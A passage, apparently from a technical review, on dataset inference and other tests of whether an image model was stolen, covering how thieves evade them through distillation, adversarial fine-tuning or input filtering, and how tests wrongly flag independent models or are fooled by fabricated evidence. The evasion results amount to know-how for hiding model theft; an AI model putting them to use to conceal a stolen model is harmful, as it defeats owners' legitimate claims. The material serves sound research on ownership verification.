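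A thief who looks at a real model's parameters cannot see which part is signal and which is noise. Suppose that the two are mixed together in the linear classifier as well. To separate them, the thief needs fresh samples. In the product y·x, the signal is always u, while the noise varies at random. Averaging y·x over n samples therefore gives u plus an error of typical length

σ√(D/n)

With σ = 0.25 and D = 900, the error is 0.75 for n = 100 and 0.075 for n = 10,000. But this average also gives the weights for a new classifier. If the signal has length 1, the new classifier's margins average about 1 even at n = 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.19. It hardly ever makes a mistake, so a thief with 100 labelled samples no longer needs the stolen model.

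Removing the private noise from the stolen weights would take far more data. If the owner trained on 50,000 examples, that noise has a length of only 0.034 on the same scale. The thief would have to know u at least that precisely to recognise the noise, which takes about 50,000 samples. Artificial samples made from the stolen weights would not help, because they would contain the same noise and averaging them would reproduce it.

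Even in this simple setting, the argument holds only if the thief's samples have labels. If they don't, the thief can label them with the stolen classifier, and the average becomes a new classifier without the private noise. The theft then helps someone who could not easily have trained a classifier alone.

Real networks also differ from the linear classifier in ways that weaken the argument. Above all, they need much more data to learn a task from scratch than to keep performing it after being modified. In Chen and colleagues' test on 500 classes from the shrunken ImageNet, a new model trained on 10% of the images had an accuracy of 36.1%. The stolen model's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 56.8% after watermark removal with the same labelled images and some unlabelled ones. Someone with this much data has a strong reason to steal. With 80% of CIFAR-10, theft gained the thief only about one percentage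 point, so the argument is much more convincing for thieves who already have most of the data.

Signal and noise in a deep network may also be impossible to separate cleanly. Some of what a network memorises could help it with unusual inputs, so removing the private trace might reduce accuracy in a way that the linear classifier does not show. This would make the trace harder to remove, but not necessarily harder to hide from the test.

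The attacker that Lu and colleagues describe may lack data, computing power or expertise, so a company with plenty of images but few engineers could still find a finished model worth stealing. The thief may also acquire the data later, or steal it along with the parameters, as could have happened in one of the breaches at Fireworks AI.

Researchers disagree about how easily a thief could collect suitable images. Chen and colleagues write that an attacker can download as many unlabelled images as they want. Liu and colleagues object that collecting many images from the same distribution as the original data is very difficult in practice. Each view is plausible for some models, since photographs of cars and dogs are available in almost any quantity, but few people outside a hospital have thousands of suitable tissue samples. An owner therefore has to judge whether a thief would lack data by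 how common the particular model's inputs are.

### Tests since 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested dataset inference on a stolen copy that had been adversarially fine-tuned. Research from those years does show what researchers now assume about thieves and their data.

*Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* describes an evasion method that needs no additional clean data from the original distribution. But the thief in that study already has the owner's dataset and trains new models instead of altering a copy of the owner's model. *Holmes* (2025) re-examines dataset inference as a way to verify ownership of vision models fine-tuned from a general model. It considers a verifier who can only query the model, and requires that a sound method not flag independently fine-tuned models as stolen.

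*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) proposes a way to trace one model's descent from another. It assumes that the thief has the parameters and enough resources to fine-tune them, and that the thief may know how the verification works and try to evade it by pruning the model or fine-tuning it several times.

*Membership is Ownership* (2026) uses private training data to verify the ownership of image generators. In its threat model, the thief has the stolen parameters and may also have data from a similar domain for fine-tuning. The method assumes only that the thief cannot get the private examples that the owner keeps as evidence. This is much safer than assuming that the thief has no suitable data, because the owner can protect those examples.

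## Evasion without retraining the copy

A thief can leave the stolen copy unchanged, use it as the teacher for a new model, and offer only this student to customers. The student has its own parameters and may never have been trained on the owner's private data, so a test for traces of that data may miss it. The argument that holders of exact copies may lack the data for evasion therefore applies only if they have to retrain the copy adversarially.

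### A student that learns from other images

In *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks*, the thief trains an ordinary classifier on the stolen dataset, uses it to label photographs from ImageNet, and trains a student model on these photographs and labels. The paper tests this approach against eleven methods of detecting whether someone trained a model on a protected dataset, including dataset inference.

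The teacher's memory of the private images shows mainly in its predictions on those images, so a student trained on photographs from elsewhere can learn to tell a cat from a truck without picking up much of that memory. In the researchers' tests, the teacher's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, was more than 1,000 times higher on new images than on private ones. The student's loss was usually less than twice as high on new images as on private ones.

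The table shows the results for dataset inference, with 100 private and 100 other images per test.

| Private data | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Teacher's p-value | Student's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 94.0% | 0.002 | 0.48 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 69.2% | 66.1% | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.45 |
| Road signs | 98.7% | 96.3% | 0.005 | 0.11 |
| Facial expressions | 68.1% | 62.6% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.14 |
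| Artistic images | 66.7% | 63.8% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.11 |
| Sketches | 86.1% | 82.9% | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.08 |

At the 1% level, the test detected every teacher and missed every student. The CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence of evasion because the test only just detected the teacher, with a p-value far larger than those of unmodified models in Maini and colleagues' experiments. The Tiny ImageNet result is better evidence, since the test detected that teacher easily and found nothing in the student.

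The ImageNet photographs also share some subjects with CIFAR-10, such as dogs and trucks. ImageNet has no deer, so the selection program chose antelopes instead. For Tiny ImageNet, the researchers removed all the overlapping classes, which may partly explain the greater loss of accuracy.

Students lost more accuracy on more specialised images. The one that recognised facial expressions lost 5.5 percentage points. The researchers did not report dataset inference results for medical images, but in tests of two watermarks on medical scans, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 90.6% and from 94.6% to 89.0%. Such losses might matter a great deal in a hospital. Still, the students learned much more from their teachers than they could have from the photographs alone. A classifier trained normally on ImageNet was only 33.2% accurate on the artistic images, compared with the student's 63.8%.

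The same study casts doubt on whether adversarial training evades detection. The researchers adversarially trained a classifier on the private CIFAR-10 images, and dataset inference detected it with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴. Szyller and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.15 for such a model, but they revealed only ten private images. If the effect stayed the same, 100 images would have given a p-value of about 0.0004, so the number of images could explain most of the difference. On this evidence, adversarial training is not necessary for evasion and may not be sufficient.

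### What a thief can do with only the parameters

The thief in that study used the private data to train the teacher, to select the ImageNet photographs that most resembled the private ones, and to find alterations that disturbed the teacher's answers. The thief then trained the student to ignore those alterations. Someone with an exact copy already has the teacher but, without the private data, cannot carry out the other steps in the same way.

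The choice of photographs affected the student's accuracy. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with a watermark, the student was 94.4% accurate when trained with the selected photographs, 91.6% with random ones from ImageNet and 66.8% with pictures of road signs. The watermark test missed all three students. A thief without the private data could therefore probably train a fairly accurate student from everyday photographs. We don't know whether dataset inference would detect that student, because the researchers did not repeat this comparison with dataset inference or report its result for a student trained without the alterations.

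The study provides more direct evidence in its comparisons with older methods, several of which need only a trained model. In one of these, *IPRemover*, Zong, Chow and colleagues (2024) assume that the thief has no data and generates all the training images from the stolen model. They report that their attack defeats leading watermarks and fingerprints.

The table shows how some of these methods performed on CIFAR-10 when applied to a classifier trained on the private data, the same kind of model that the thief of a copy would hold. MeFA, another fingerprinting test, combines membership inference results for 100 images.

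| Method | What the thief does | Accuracy | Dataset inference p-value | MeFA p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leaves the copy unchanged | 94.8% | 0.002 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes half of the copy's parameters and fine-tunes it on 5,000 ImageNet photographs | 86.9% | 0.0095 | 0.12 |
| I-BAU | Fine-tunes the copy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs to resist alterations that fool it on many images | 89.9% | 0.036 | 0.999 |
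| NAD | Trains a student that starts from the copy's parameters | 92.1% | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Zero-shot distillation | Trains a student on artificial images made from the copy | 93.8% | 0.002 | – |
| IPRemover | Also trains a student on artificial images, but with a different procedure | 85.3% | 0.13 | 0.9999 |

I-BAU is a form of adversarial fine-tuning, so it is a partial exception to the lack of tests on adversarially fine-tuned copies. Unlike the training that Szyller and colleagues used, which finds a separate alteration for each image, it looks for a single alteration that makes the model misclassify many images. I-BAU was designed to remove hidden triggers, but with 5,000 photographs from another collection, it also let the copy escape detection at the 1% threshold and lowered its accuracy by about five percentage points. An owner who used a 5% threshold would still have detected the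 copy.

IPRemover shows that a thief may be able to evade the test without any real images, but the student misclassified about 15 of every 100 images instead of 5. Zero-shot distillation lowered accuracy by only one percentage point but did not evade the test. The researchers suggest that zero-shot distillation passes on the teacher's memory because it searches for images on which student and teacher disagree most. But by their own account, IPRemover also searches for such images, so this explanation is incomplete. IPRemover may have removed more of the trace because its student copied the teacher less accurately.

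Some of these models only narrowly evaded detection. If each p-value came from a single test and the measured differences stayed the same, an owner would reach the 1% level against the I-BAU model with about 170 private images instead of 100, and against the IPRemover student with about 430. A second test does not necessarily help, since MeFA produced no evidence against either model.

*Detecting Generative Model Inversion Attacks for Protecting Intellectual Property* also concludes that watermarks and fingerprints are ineffective when a thief reconstructs training data from a model, and focuses instead on detecting such attacks.

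A thief could also leave the copy unchanged and process customers' images before they reach it. Nayak and colleagues proposed one such method, DAD, in 2022 to protect models against adversarial examples. It tries to recognise manipulated images and removes fine detail from them. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 37.37% and lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points. Nobody appears to have tested DAD against dataset inference, and it may not react to Blind Walk's random noise. But *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* tests a related method, ZIP, which uses an image generator to clean every input. Dataset inference then gave a p-value of 0.105, although accuracy fell to 83.2% and MeFA still detected the model. Query-based tests generally assume that a service passes the verifier's inputs to the model unchanged and returns its real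 answers. *Cert-LAS* (2026) finds the same assumption of a "faithful" response in watermark tests for image generators.

### A stolen model that makes its own training data

A thief who wants to distil a stolen image classifier has to find or make images for it to label. A stolen image generator produces a practically unlimited supply of suitable images on request, so the argument that the thief may lack data hardly applies.

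*Membership is Ownership* shows what this can do to a test based on private data. The study concerns diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. To train one, developers mix noise into real images and have the model predict the noise:

x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

Here x is the image, ε is random noise, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller when there is more noise. If the model predicts ε′ instead of ε, the verifier can use the prediction to calculate a reconstructed image x′. Its error is

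x′ − x = √((1 − a)/a) · (ε − ε′)

The better the model predicts the noise, the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. Models tend to predict the noise better for images they trained on, much as classifiers tend to give their training images larger margins.

The owner sets aside some of the training images as secret evidence, such as 5,000 of the 50,000 images from CIFAR-10. The test then works as follows:

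1. The verifier, who has access to the suspect model's parameters, reconstructs each secret image at 50 random noise levels and takes the 25th percentile of the errors as its score.
2. The verifier compares the score with a threshold for that image, set so that a model that never trained on it should fall below the threshold only 0.1% of the time.
3. A statistical test checks whether more of the 5,000 images fall below their thresholds than chance would explain, with a required p-value of less than 10⁻⁶.
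4. The owner's own model must also reconstruct the secret images much better than public models do, which guards against images that are easy for any model.

About five images would fall below their thresholds by chance, and 20 would be enough to reach the required p-value. With the owner's CIFAR-10 model, about three quarters of the training images fall below their thresholds.

The table shows what happened when the researchers modified a copy of that model or trained a student from it. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

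| Suspect model | AUC | Training images below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified copy | 0.982 | 75.3% |
| Copy fine-tuned to change the overall distribution of its images | 0.982 | 75.5% |
| Copy fine-tuned in the ordinary way | 0.981 | 75.4% |
| Copy with a little noise added to its parameters | 0.981 | 74.4% |
| Copy with ten times as much noise | 0.976 | 79.6% |
| Student trained on 50,000 images generated by the copy | 0.492 | 0.0% |

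Changing the copy made almost no difference, but the student showed no trace. Its AUC was 0.492, about chance, so a more lenient p-value threshold would not have helped.

However, the comparison does not show that training a student works better than every way of changing the copy. Fine-tuning lasted only 500 steps, while the student trained for 100,000, so longer fine-tuning might also have worked.

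### Why distilled classifiers kept a trace

In 2021, Maini and colleagues still detected classifiers that a thief had distilled without data, although with p-values of only about 1%. Those students had no more contact with the private images than the diffusion student did, but what they learned from their teacher was different.

Dataset inference relies on the teacher's decision boundary, which the distilled classifiers copied by learning to match the teacher on images where it and the student disagreed. The diffusion student learned from finished pictures and was never trained to match the teacher's noise predictions, which *Membership is Ownership* uses to recognise training images. The teacher may predict the noise in a private photograph unusually well, but the pictures it generates will not show this unless one of them reproduces that photograph almost exactly.

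This explanation fits both results, but no experiment has tested it directly. One could test it by training two diffusion students from the same stolen model, one on finished images and the other to match the model's noise predictions. If the explanation is right, the student trained on noise predictions should retain more of the trace.

Privacy research supports the claim about classifiers. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) trained teachers on 30,000 CIFAR-10 images and students on 14,725 others, after removing near-duplicates. Membership inference on the teachers' images was less accurate on average when the researchers attacked the students instead of the teachers, but for many images it worked nearly as well.

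In one example, a teacher trained on a photograph of a red parrot was more likely to predict a bird in other pictures with similar red tones, and the student learned this tendency. From the predictions for ten other images, only two of which showed birds, the researchers could tell with 73% accuracy whether the parrot had been in the teacher's training set.

The trace became stronger when the student's images included near-duplicates of the teacher's. A thief who uses very different images should therefore pass on less of it, as *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* also suggests. Distillation can hide or weaken the evidence, but Jagielski and colleagues point out that a student cannot reveal more about the teacher's data than the teacher does, because it gets all its information about that data through the teacher.

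Their attack is too demanding to replace Blind Walk in most disputes because it involves training 100 or more additional models, and its strongest version requires knowing which images the student trained on. But it suggests that some private images leave a much clearer trace than others. An owner could use their own models to identify these images before testing a suspect, and a test based on them might detect students that a random sample misses. The owner would still have to check that independent models do not react to the same images.

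### Comparing whole collections of images

A trace may also survive in an image generator's output as a whole. In *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) randomly split each of three image collections in half and trained a teacher model on one half. They then trained student models only on images the teacher had generated. Three tests that examine one image at a time worked on the teachers but did little better than chance on the students, much as in *Membership is Ownership*.

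The students' images were still more like the half of the data the teacher was trained on than the other half. If one half happens to contain slightly more red cars, a teacher trained on it will probably generate slightly more of them too, and the student will learn to do the same. This difference would not show in how the student treats any particular photograph of a car.

Li and colleagues measure the resemblance with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two collections, X and Y:

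MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The function k is high for pairs of similar images. The first two terms measure similarity within each collection, and the last measures similarity between them. The result is close to zero if both collections come from the same distribution. A verifier compares the student's images with the owner's in this way, and then with a reference collection that the teacher did not use. If the student's images are consistently closer to the owner's, the teacher probably trained on the owner's images.

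This test separated the two cases almost perfectly in the main experiments. It was still about 92% accurate when the teacher had used only 30% of the images in the disputed collection. With the smallest samples, 600 disputed and 1,200 reference images, accuracy fell to 83%.

An owner whose image generator was stolen could therefore have some evidence against a distilled student. However, like dataset inference, the test needs a reference collection of the same kind as the private data. Li and colleagues also give the verifier access to the student's parameters, and the students in their experiments were not designed to evade this test. They caution that a statistical resemblance is evidence of influence but not necessarily legal proof of infringement.

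Before any theft, owners can add a watermark meant to survive distillation. In one experiment with *DeepTracer*, a thief trained an imitation of a marked classifier, then a second imitation from the first. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 81.4% and then to 76.7%, but the watermark still worked 98.5% of the time in the last model. Such a watermark is useful only if independent models don't respond to it. *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* tested another watermark designed to survive distillation. Its strongest version worked 94.4% of the time on the student, but also 92.9% of the time on an unmarked model.

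### Does a student count as a copy?

A distilled student has new parameters, so it is not an exact copy. Maini and colleagues nevertheless treat data-free distillation as theft, because it transfers the knowledge that the owner's model gained from private data. *Membership is Ownership* uses a narrower threat model, which covers changes to the stolen parameters, excludes training from scratch, and treats distillation as a borderline case.

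The narrower definition makes sense for describing what a test can detect, but it does not settle whether the owner has suffered a theft. In the diffusion experiment, the thief first had to obtain the owner's model, and the student learned everything from that model's output. If the thief sells access to the student, the owner faces the same competitor as before. Calling the student independent merely because it passed the test would also be circular, since the test is supposed to determine whether a model is independent.

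Maini and colleagues' broader definition also has a problem, because even if the diffusion student contains some information from the owner's training set, as Li and colleagues' results suggest, a particular test may not detect it.

If the thief began with an exact copy, that copy may remain the best evidence. The student's parameters reveal little if they were random at the start of training, but a court could order the thief to disclose where the student's training images or labels came from. Records of the distillation, or the stolen file, might then prove the theft even though the student's behaviour cannot.

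### What the thief pays

Distilling a small classifier takes little time. The method in *Evading Data Provenance in Deep Neural Networks* took about 12 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one consumer graphics card, and IPRemover took about 23. For these models, the main drawback of evasion is lost accuracy. The loss ranged from less than one percentage point for a thief with the private data to almost ten for one without any.

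Image generators take more computing. Li and colleagues report training times for their teachers and for students made with two distillation methods. The table shows these times converted to days on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

| Images | Teacher | Student (DMD) | Student (Diff-Instruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 days | 4 days | 2 days |
| Animal faces | 10 days | 4 days | 2 days |
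| Human faces | 20 days | 4 days | 2 days |

The students needed between 10% and 80% of the teachers' computing time. They also generate an image in one step, whereas ordinary diffusion models need many, so a thief might recover some of the expense by running a cheaper service. Because distillation also has a legitimate use in speeding up generation, it is not in itself evidence of an attempt to hide anything.

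In *Membership is Ownership*, the student needed a long training run of its own, but generating its training data took little computation. The 50,000 images, at ten steps each, took 500,000 passes through the stolen network. The student then processed 12.8 million images during training, counting repetitions, and learning from an image takes more computation than a single pass. If the two networks are of similar size, generating the data added less than 4% to the computation used for training.

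The study does not report how good the student's images were, so any loss in quality is unknown. A student that generates poor images would be of little use to the thief, even if it evaded the test.

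## When dataset inference accuses an independent model

The evasion methods described so far cause false negatives. Dataset inference can also produce false positives by flagging honest developers. This risk does not depend on how a thief obtained the owner's model, so it matters as much to an owner who suspects an exact copy as to one who suspects extraction.

False positives weaken even correct accusations. Suppose one in ten of the models an owner tests is a stolen copy, and the test flags 99% of copies. If it also flags 1% of independent models, about 92% of the flagged models are stolen. If it flags half of the independent models, only 18% are. A false positive could also lead the owner into a costly lawsuit against an innocent company.

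### Small samples in the linear classifier

Suppose that a verifier tests a linear classifier with D noise dimensions on k private and k public examples, and sets the threshold halfway between the gaps expected for stolen and independent models. The probability of flagging an independent model is then

1 − Φ(√(kD)/(2√(2m)))

With m = 50,000 training examples, the denominator is about 632. For D = 10 and k = 10,000, the numerator is about 316, and the probability of a false positive is 1 − Φ(0.5) = 0.309. For D = 900 and k = 10, the probability is 1 − Φ(0.15), or about 0.44. Szyller and colleagues give 0.159 for the first case because their derivation omits a factor of 2 when it inserts the threshold, so the test's false positive rate is higher than they reported.

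To reduce the probability to 1% with D = 900, the owner would have to reveal about 2,400 private examples. With D = 10, even revealing all 50,000 would leave it at 13%.

The formula assumes that the owner, the public collection and the independent developer all draw their data from the same distribution, and that both models train on m examples. Szyller and colleagues also argue that D has to be below 10, because more noise would make the classifier inaccurate, but this depends on how strong the signal is. Their proof assumes that ‖u‖ is at most 1/√m and that σ² is greater than 1/√m. By their own approximation, accuracy on new data then stays below Φ(1/√D), which is 84% even for D = 1, so no classifier could reach the 90% that their theorem requires. If ‖u‖ and σ are both 1, a classifier with D = 900 hardly ever makes a mistake, so their argument does not show that the case with 900 dimensions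 is unrealistic.

The halfway threshold is a bigger limitation, because dataset inference uses a t-test instead. For an independent linear classifier, the private and public examples come from the same distribution, so a t-test at the 1% level flags about 1% of such classifiers, however few examples the owner reveals. A small sample makes the test miss thefts. With D = 900 and ten examples of each kind, it would detect a stolen linear classifier only about 2% of the time. The linear result shows that ten examples contain very little information in this setting, but it does not show that the published test accuses honest developers.

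### A theorem about deep networks

Szyller and colleagues also prove a theorem about deep networks. It defines the margin p(f, x) as the model's output for the correct class minus its highest output for any other class. The owner's model f_V and an independent model f_I have the same structure and train on separate samples from one distribution. The theorem states that for some prior, meaning a probability distribution over the parameters, the following holds with probability at least one half:

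|E[p(f_V, x) − p(f_I, x)]| ≤ ε

They conclude that the test will produce false positives with probability at least one half, regardless of how many private samples the owner reveals.

The proof treats both models as versions of one reference network with random noise added to the parameters. The noise is small enough to change no output by more than ε/4. Each model's average margin is then within ε/2 of the reference network's, so the two models' average margins differ by at most ε. But networks trained by separate teams usually have very different parameters, and the proof does not show that such small noise can account for the difference. The probability of one half is the chance that the noise stays small enough, so it does not measure the rate of false accusations.

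The theorem also doesn't lead directly to the conclusion, because it compares two models, while dataset inference compares two groups of images on one model. To connect the two comparisons, Szyller and colleagues cite a known bound on how far a network's performance on its training data can differ from its performance on new data. If that bound were tight enough to matter here, the owner's own model would treat private and public images almost alike. The test would then find no difference between them in any model, stolen or independent, and would usually be inconclusive. The theorem therefore gives little support to the claim about false positives, which has to rest on experiments.

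### An honest developer with similar data

In the main experiment, Szyller and colleagues randomly split CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images in half. They trained the owner's model on one half and an honest developer's model on the other. The standard test images served as the public collection, as in 2021, and the researchers trained a third model on them to repeat the original control. They then did the same with CIFAR-100. The table gives averages over five runs, with ten private images per test.

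| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 effect size (p-value) | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 effect size (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's, trained on the first half | 0.87 | 1.62 (10⁻¹⁸) | 0.65 | 1.80 (10⁻³⁰) |
| Honest developer's, trained on the second half | 0.87 | 1.14 (10⁻⁸) | 0.66 | 0.32 (10⁻²) |
| Original control, trained on the public images | 0.64 | −0.29 (0.46) | 0.51 | −0.37 (0.67) |

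On CIFAR-10, the effect in the honest developer's model was 70% as large as in the owner's model, and the test flagged it as stolen with high confidence. The CIFAR-100 result was much weaker, with an effect 18% as large as the owner's and a p-value of about 0.01.

As the owner revealed more private images, from ten up to 100, the evidence against the independent model grew stronger, just as it did for the owner's model. A chance difference would tend to fade in a larger sample, so something systematic must have caused this one.

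Raising the cutoff enough to clear the honest developer would probably also clear some thieves. That developer's CIFAR-10 model had an effect size of 1.14, well above the 0.406 that Maini and colleagues measured for a model distilled without data from a stolen copy. The comparison is rough because the training sets differed in size.

Honest developers may well have the same kind of data as the owner. Szyller and colleagues give the example of two companies that buy synthetic financial data for the same region from one vendor, which generates a separate set for each client. Companies that model the same narrow subject could also independently end up with very similar data.

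### A gap that memorisation cannot explain

The result is puzzling because the honest developer's model was trained on neither the owner's half nor the public images. Both groups contain photographs of the same ten classes, so the model should behave similarly on both.

Szyller and colleagues tested two explanations, both involving a flaw in the confidence regressor. The regressor might have fitted the particular public images too closely, so they added an equal number of the honest developer's images to the public group and retrained it. The honest model's effect size fell from 1.14 to 0.83, but the p-value was still about 10⁻¹¹. The regressor might also have been too simple, so they doubled its layers from two to four. The honest model's effect size was then 0.84, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁷. The owner's effect size also fell, to 1.34 in the first test and 1.30 in the second, so the honest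 model's was still more than 60% of the owner's in both.

They conclude that the margins of models trained on the same distribution are hard to tell apart, and leave the false positives as an open problem. *Holmes*, the 2025 study of fine-tuned vision models, similarly suggests that such models learn "common features" from their data. Similarity between two models could explain why a regressor fitted to one also works on the other, but not why the independent model would respond differently to two groups of unseen images.

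Some difference between the groups other than their use in training must cause the gap. One group might be harder to classify, although a large difference in difficulty would be surprising because CIFAR-10's creators selected its test images at random. The software might also prepare the groups differently. Developers often crop and flip training images at random, and if Blind Walk measured the private images in that form but the public ones unaltered, any model might show a gap.

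A third possibility is that the verifier scored images that were also used to fit the regressor. An image that is unusually hard for one model is often hard for another, so a regressor that had memorised images might partly recognise them from the honest model's distances. The results with extra data and a larger regressor make this less likely but do not rule it out.

Szyller and colleagues do not report two measurements that would narrow down the cause. One is to compare the honest model's distances directly, without the regressor. The other is to replace the public images with a third random part of the training collection that neither party used. If the gap then disappeared, the cause would be the public images or their preparation.

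### Why the original control missed the problem

The 2021 experiments did not reveal this problem because Maini and colleagues had trained their independent model on the public images. Training widened the model's margins around those images, which lowered the effect size and could hide any tendency of the test to score private images as stolen.

The split experiment suggests how much bias the control might have hidden. If training were the only influence, a model trained on the public images should favour them about as strongly as the owner's model favours the private ones, with an effect size of around −1.6. The CIFAR-10 control's effect size was −0.29. A bias of 1.14 towards the private images, as in the honest developer's model, would account for most of the difference. This estimate is rough because the control trained on fewer images and effect sizes do not simply add up.

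The same flaw helps explain why the 2021 control for CIFAR-100 had a strongly negative effect size. Szyller and colleagues add that the regressor was fitted to the same public images, which probably made the test look more reliable than it was.

A better control model is trained on neither the owner's data nor the comparison images. The choice of comparison images matters just as much. Before training, an owner can set aside a random part of the private data and later use it in place of a public collection. For a model that never used the owner's data, the two parts differ only by chance, so a t-test at the 1% level should flag about 1% of independent models, even if their developers have data from the same source. This requires the verifier to prepare both parts in the same way and to score only images that were not used to fit the regressor. Dziedzic and colleagues split SVHN at random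 for their test of encoders, and the test flagged neither of the independent encoders.

Szyller and colleagues conclude that dataset inference is suitable only for owners whose data has a "definitively unique distribution", and that avoiding false positives elsewhere may be impossible. This seems too pessimistic for owners who set aside comparison images in advance, though those who did not are in a more difficult position. Choosing the comparison images at random does not protect a developer who legitimately obtained some of the owner's other images, for instance from a shared supplier, because that developer's model did train on them.

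### Fine-tuned models

Many developers now start from a large published model and fine-tune it on their own data. *Holmes* repeats the split experiment for such models. The researchers fine-tuned two networks of different types, both pretrained on ImageNet, each on a different half of CIFAR-10. Dataset inference flagged each one as stolen from the other, with p-values of about 10⁻⁴⁸ and 10⁻²⁸. It also flagged, with a p-value of about 10⁻²¹, a model that had been fine-tuned on images with added noise and was only 63.5% accurate.

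In a second experiment, the owner fine-tuned CLIP, a widely used image model, on CIFAR-10 or on 200 classes from ImageNet. The independent developer started from another version of CLIP and fine-tuned it on TinyImages or on 200 different ImageNet classes. The table gives effect sizes and p-values for dataset inference and for the method that *Holmes* proposes. Each test used 100 images. The two methods' effect sizes are on different scales.

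| Suspect | CIFAR-10, dataset inference | CIFAR-10, *Holmes* | ImageNet, dataset inference | ImageNet, *Holmes* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.96 (10⁻¹⁵) | 0.18 (10⁻¹⁴) | 0.54 (10⁻⁸) | 0.37 (10⁻³⁶) |
| Fine-tuned copy | 0.96 (10⁻¹⁵) | 0.12 (10⁻⁹) | 0.54 (10⁻⁹) | 0.17 (10⁻¹⁰) |
| Model distilled without data | 0.10 (10⁻³) | 0.13 (10⁻⁹) | 0.15 (10⁻³) | 0.10 (10⁻⁴) |
| Independent model | 0.72 (10⁻⁹) | −0.03 (0.20) | 0.54 (10⁻⁸) | −0.61 (0.99) |

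On ImageNet, dataset inference gave the exact copy and the independent model the same result, so no threshold could separate them. The independent model had been fine-tuned on different classes, so similar fine-tuning data probably did not cause the match. But both developers started from versions of CLIP, so the models may have shared something from their earlier training.

An owner can still recognise an unaltered copy because its answers are identical to the original's. False positives matter once the thief has changed the copy, because the owner then has to rely on a statistical resemblance that independently trained models may share.

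The method in *Holmes* avoids false positives by learning what an independent model looks like. The owner creates two extra models, called shadow models. The first stands in for an independent developer's model and is made by fine-tuning the same published model on only half of the private data, leaving out the images that the owner's model learned best. The second starts as a copy of the owner's model and is trained on altered versions of some of those images with wrong labels, which disrupts what the model had learned about them. A small classifier then learns how the owner's model differs from both.

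The method needed both shadow models. It flagged the independent CIFAR-10 model with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰ without the stand-in for an innocent model, and about 10⁻¹⁵ without the other shadow model. Szyller and colleagues had also suggested using many shadow models to reduce false positives. The evidence for the new method is still limited because the independent models in the table come from different image collections, an easier case than the two halves of CIFAR-10 on which dataset inference failed.

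### Owners who fabricate evidence

Szyller and colleagues asked whether a dishonest owner could deliberately produce false positives. Liu and Zhang (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* that this is possible for common types of watermark and fingerprint. The accuser alters inputs so that independent models respond to them as a stolen model would, then submits these adversarial examples as evidence. The accusation can succeed because many adversarial examples work on models other than the one used to make them. Liu and Zhang argue that preventing such claims is as difficult as preventing these transferable examples in general.

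Dataset inference has the same weakness. Shao and colleagues tested what happens when an accuser falsely claims that a model was trained on certain images. Even with unaltered images, dataset inference gave an effect size of 0.79 and a p-value of 0.01, which counts as a detection at their benchmark's 5% level. The accuser then altered the images slightly to make the model more confident in the correct labels.

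Three of the five methods of alteration made the evidence stronger, whether the accuser had the model's parameters or only query access. With query access, these three methods gave effect sizes between 1.53 and 1.97, and the smallest p-value was about 10⁻⁷². This fabricated evidence looked stronger than the evidence from images that really were in a model's training set, which gave an effect size of 1.33 and a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵. One of the other methods instead made the model look independent.

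Registering evidence with a trusted party before a dispute does not necessarily prevent false accusations. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes an accuser who registers a transferable fingerprint early and then claims ownership of models that other developers register later. In its experiments, adversarial examples generated by a simple method made independent models look about as similar to the accuser's model as reused ones did, or more so. The paper proposes a targeted fingerprint meant to resist such claims.

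A more complicated test can also be harder to fool. Shao and colleagues found that only one of ten forgeries succeeded against ZeroMark, a watermark test that examines how a model behaves near its decision boundary. *Data Taggants* (2025), from Meta, says that earlier methods of verifying dataset ownership lack guarantees against false positives. It proposes that owners mark their data before anyone trains on it.

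A neutral verifier could choose the images at random from a training set that the owner had committed to earlier, instead of accepting the owner's selection. The verifier could also run the test on several models known to be innocent. The test would tend to flag these models as stolen too if someone had altered the images to incriminate models in general, or if the owner was honest but the comparison was biased. The original dataset inference procedure includes neither safeguard.

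### The privacy cost of more evidence

Testing an innocent model does not compromise the owner's privacy if the verifier runs the test on its own computers. But sending queries to a suspect's server does compromise it, and if the suspect is innocent, the owner may have needlessly given patients' scans to a competitor.

Revealing more images reduces the effect of chance, so an owner with a properly chosen comparison set could detect a weaker trace. In the split experiment, however, more images strengthened a false accusation. An owner in that position would lose privacy and become more confident in the wrong answer.

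Images that the owner has revealed are less useful in later disputes. The recipient could train a future model on them, and a test using the same images might then flag that model even though its developer had stolen nothing. Testing each suspect with new images is safest. At 100 images per test, an owner with 50,000 could test 500 suspects, but a hospital with 2,000 scans would run out after 20 tests.

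A court-appointed expert could avoid this by running the suspect model without showing its developer the images, but usually only late in a dispute. Szyller and colleagues conclude that dataset inference may be unusable in fields such as healthcare.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

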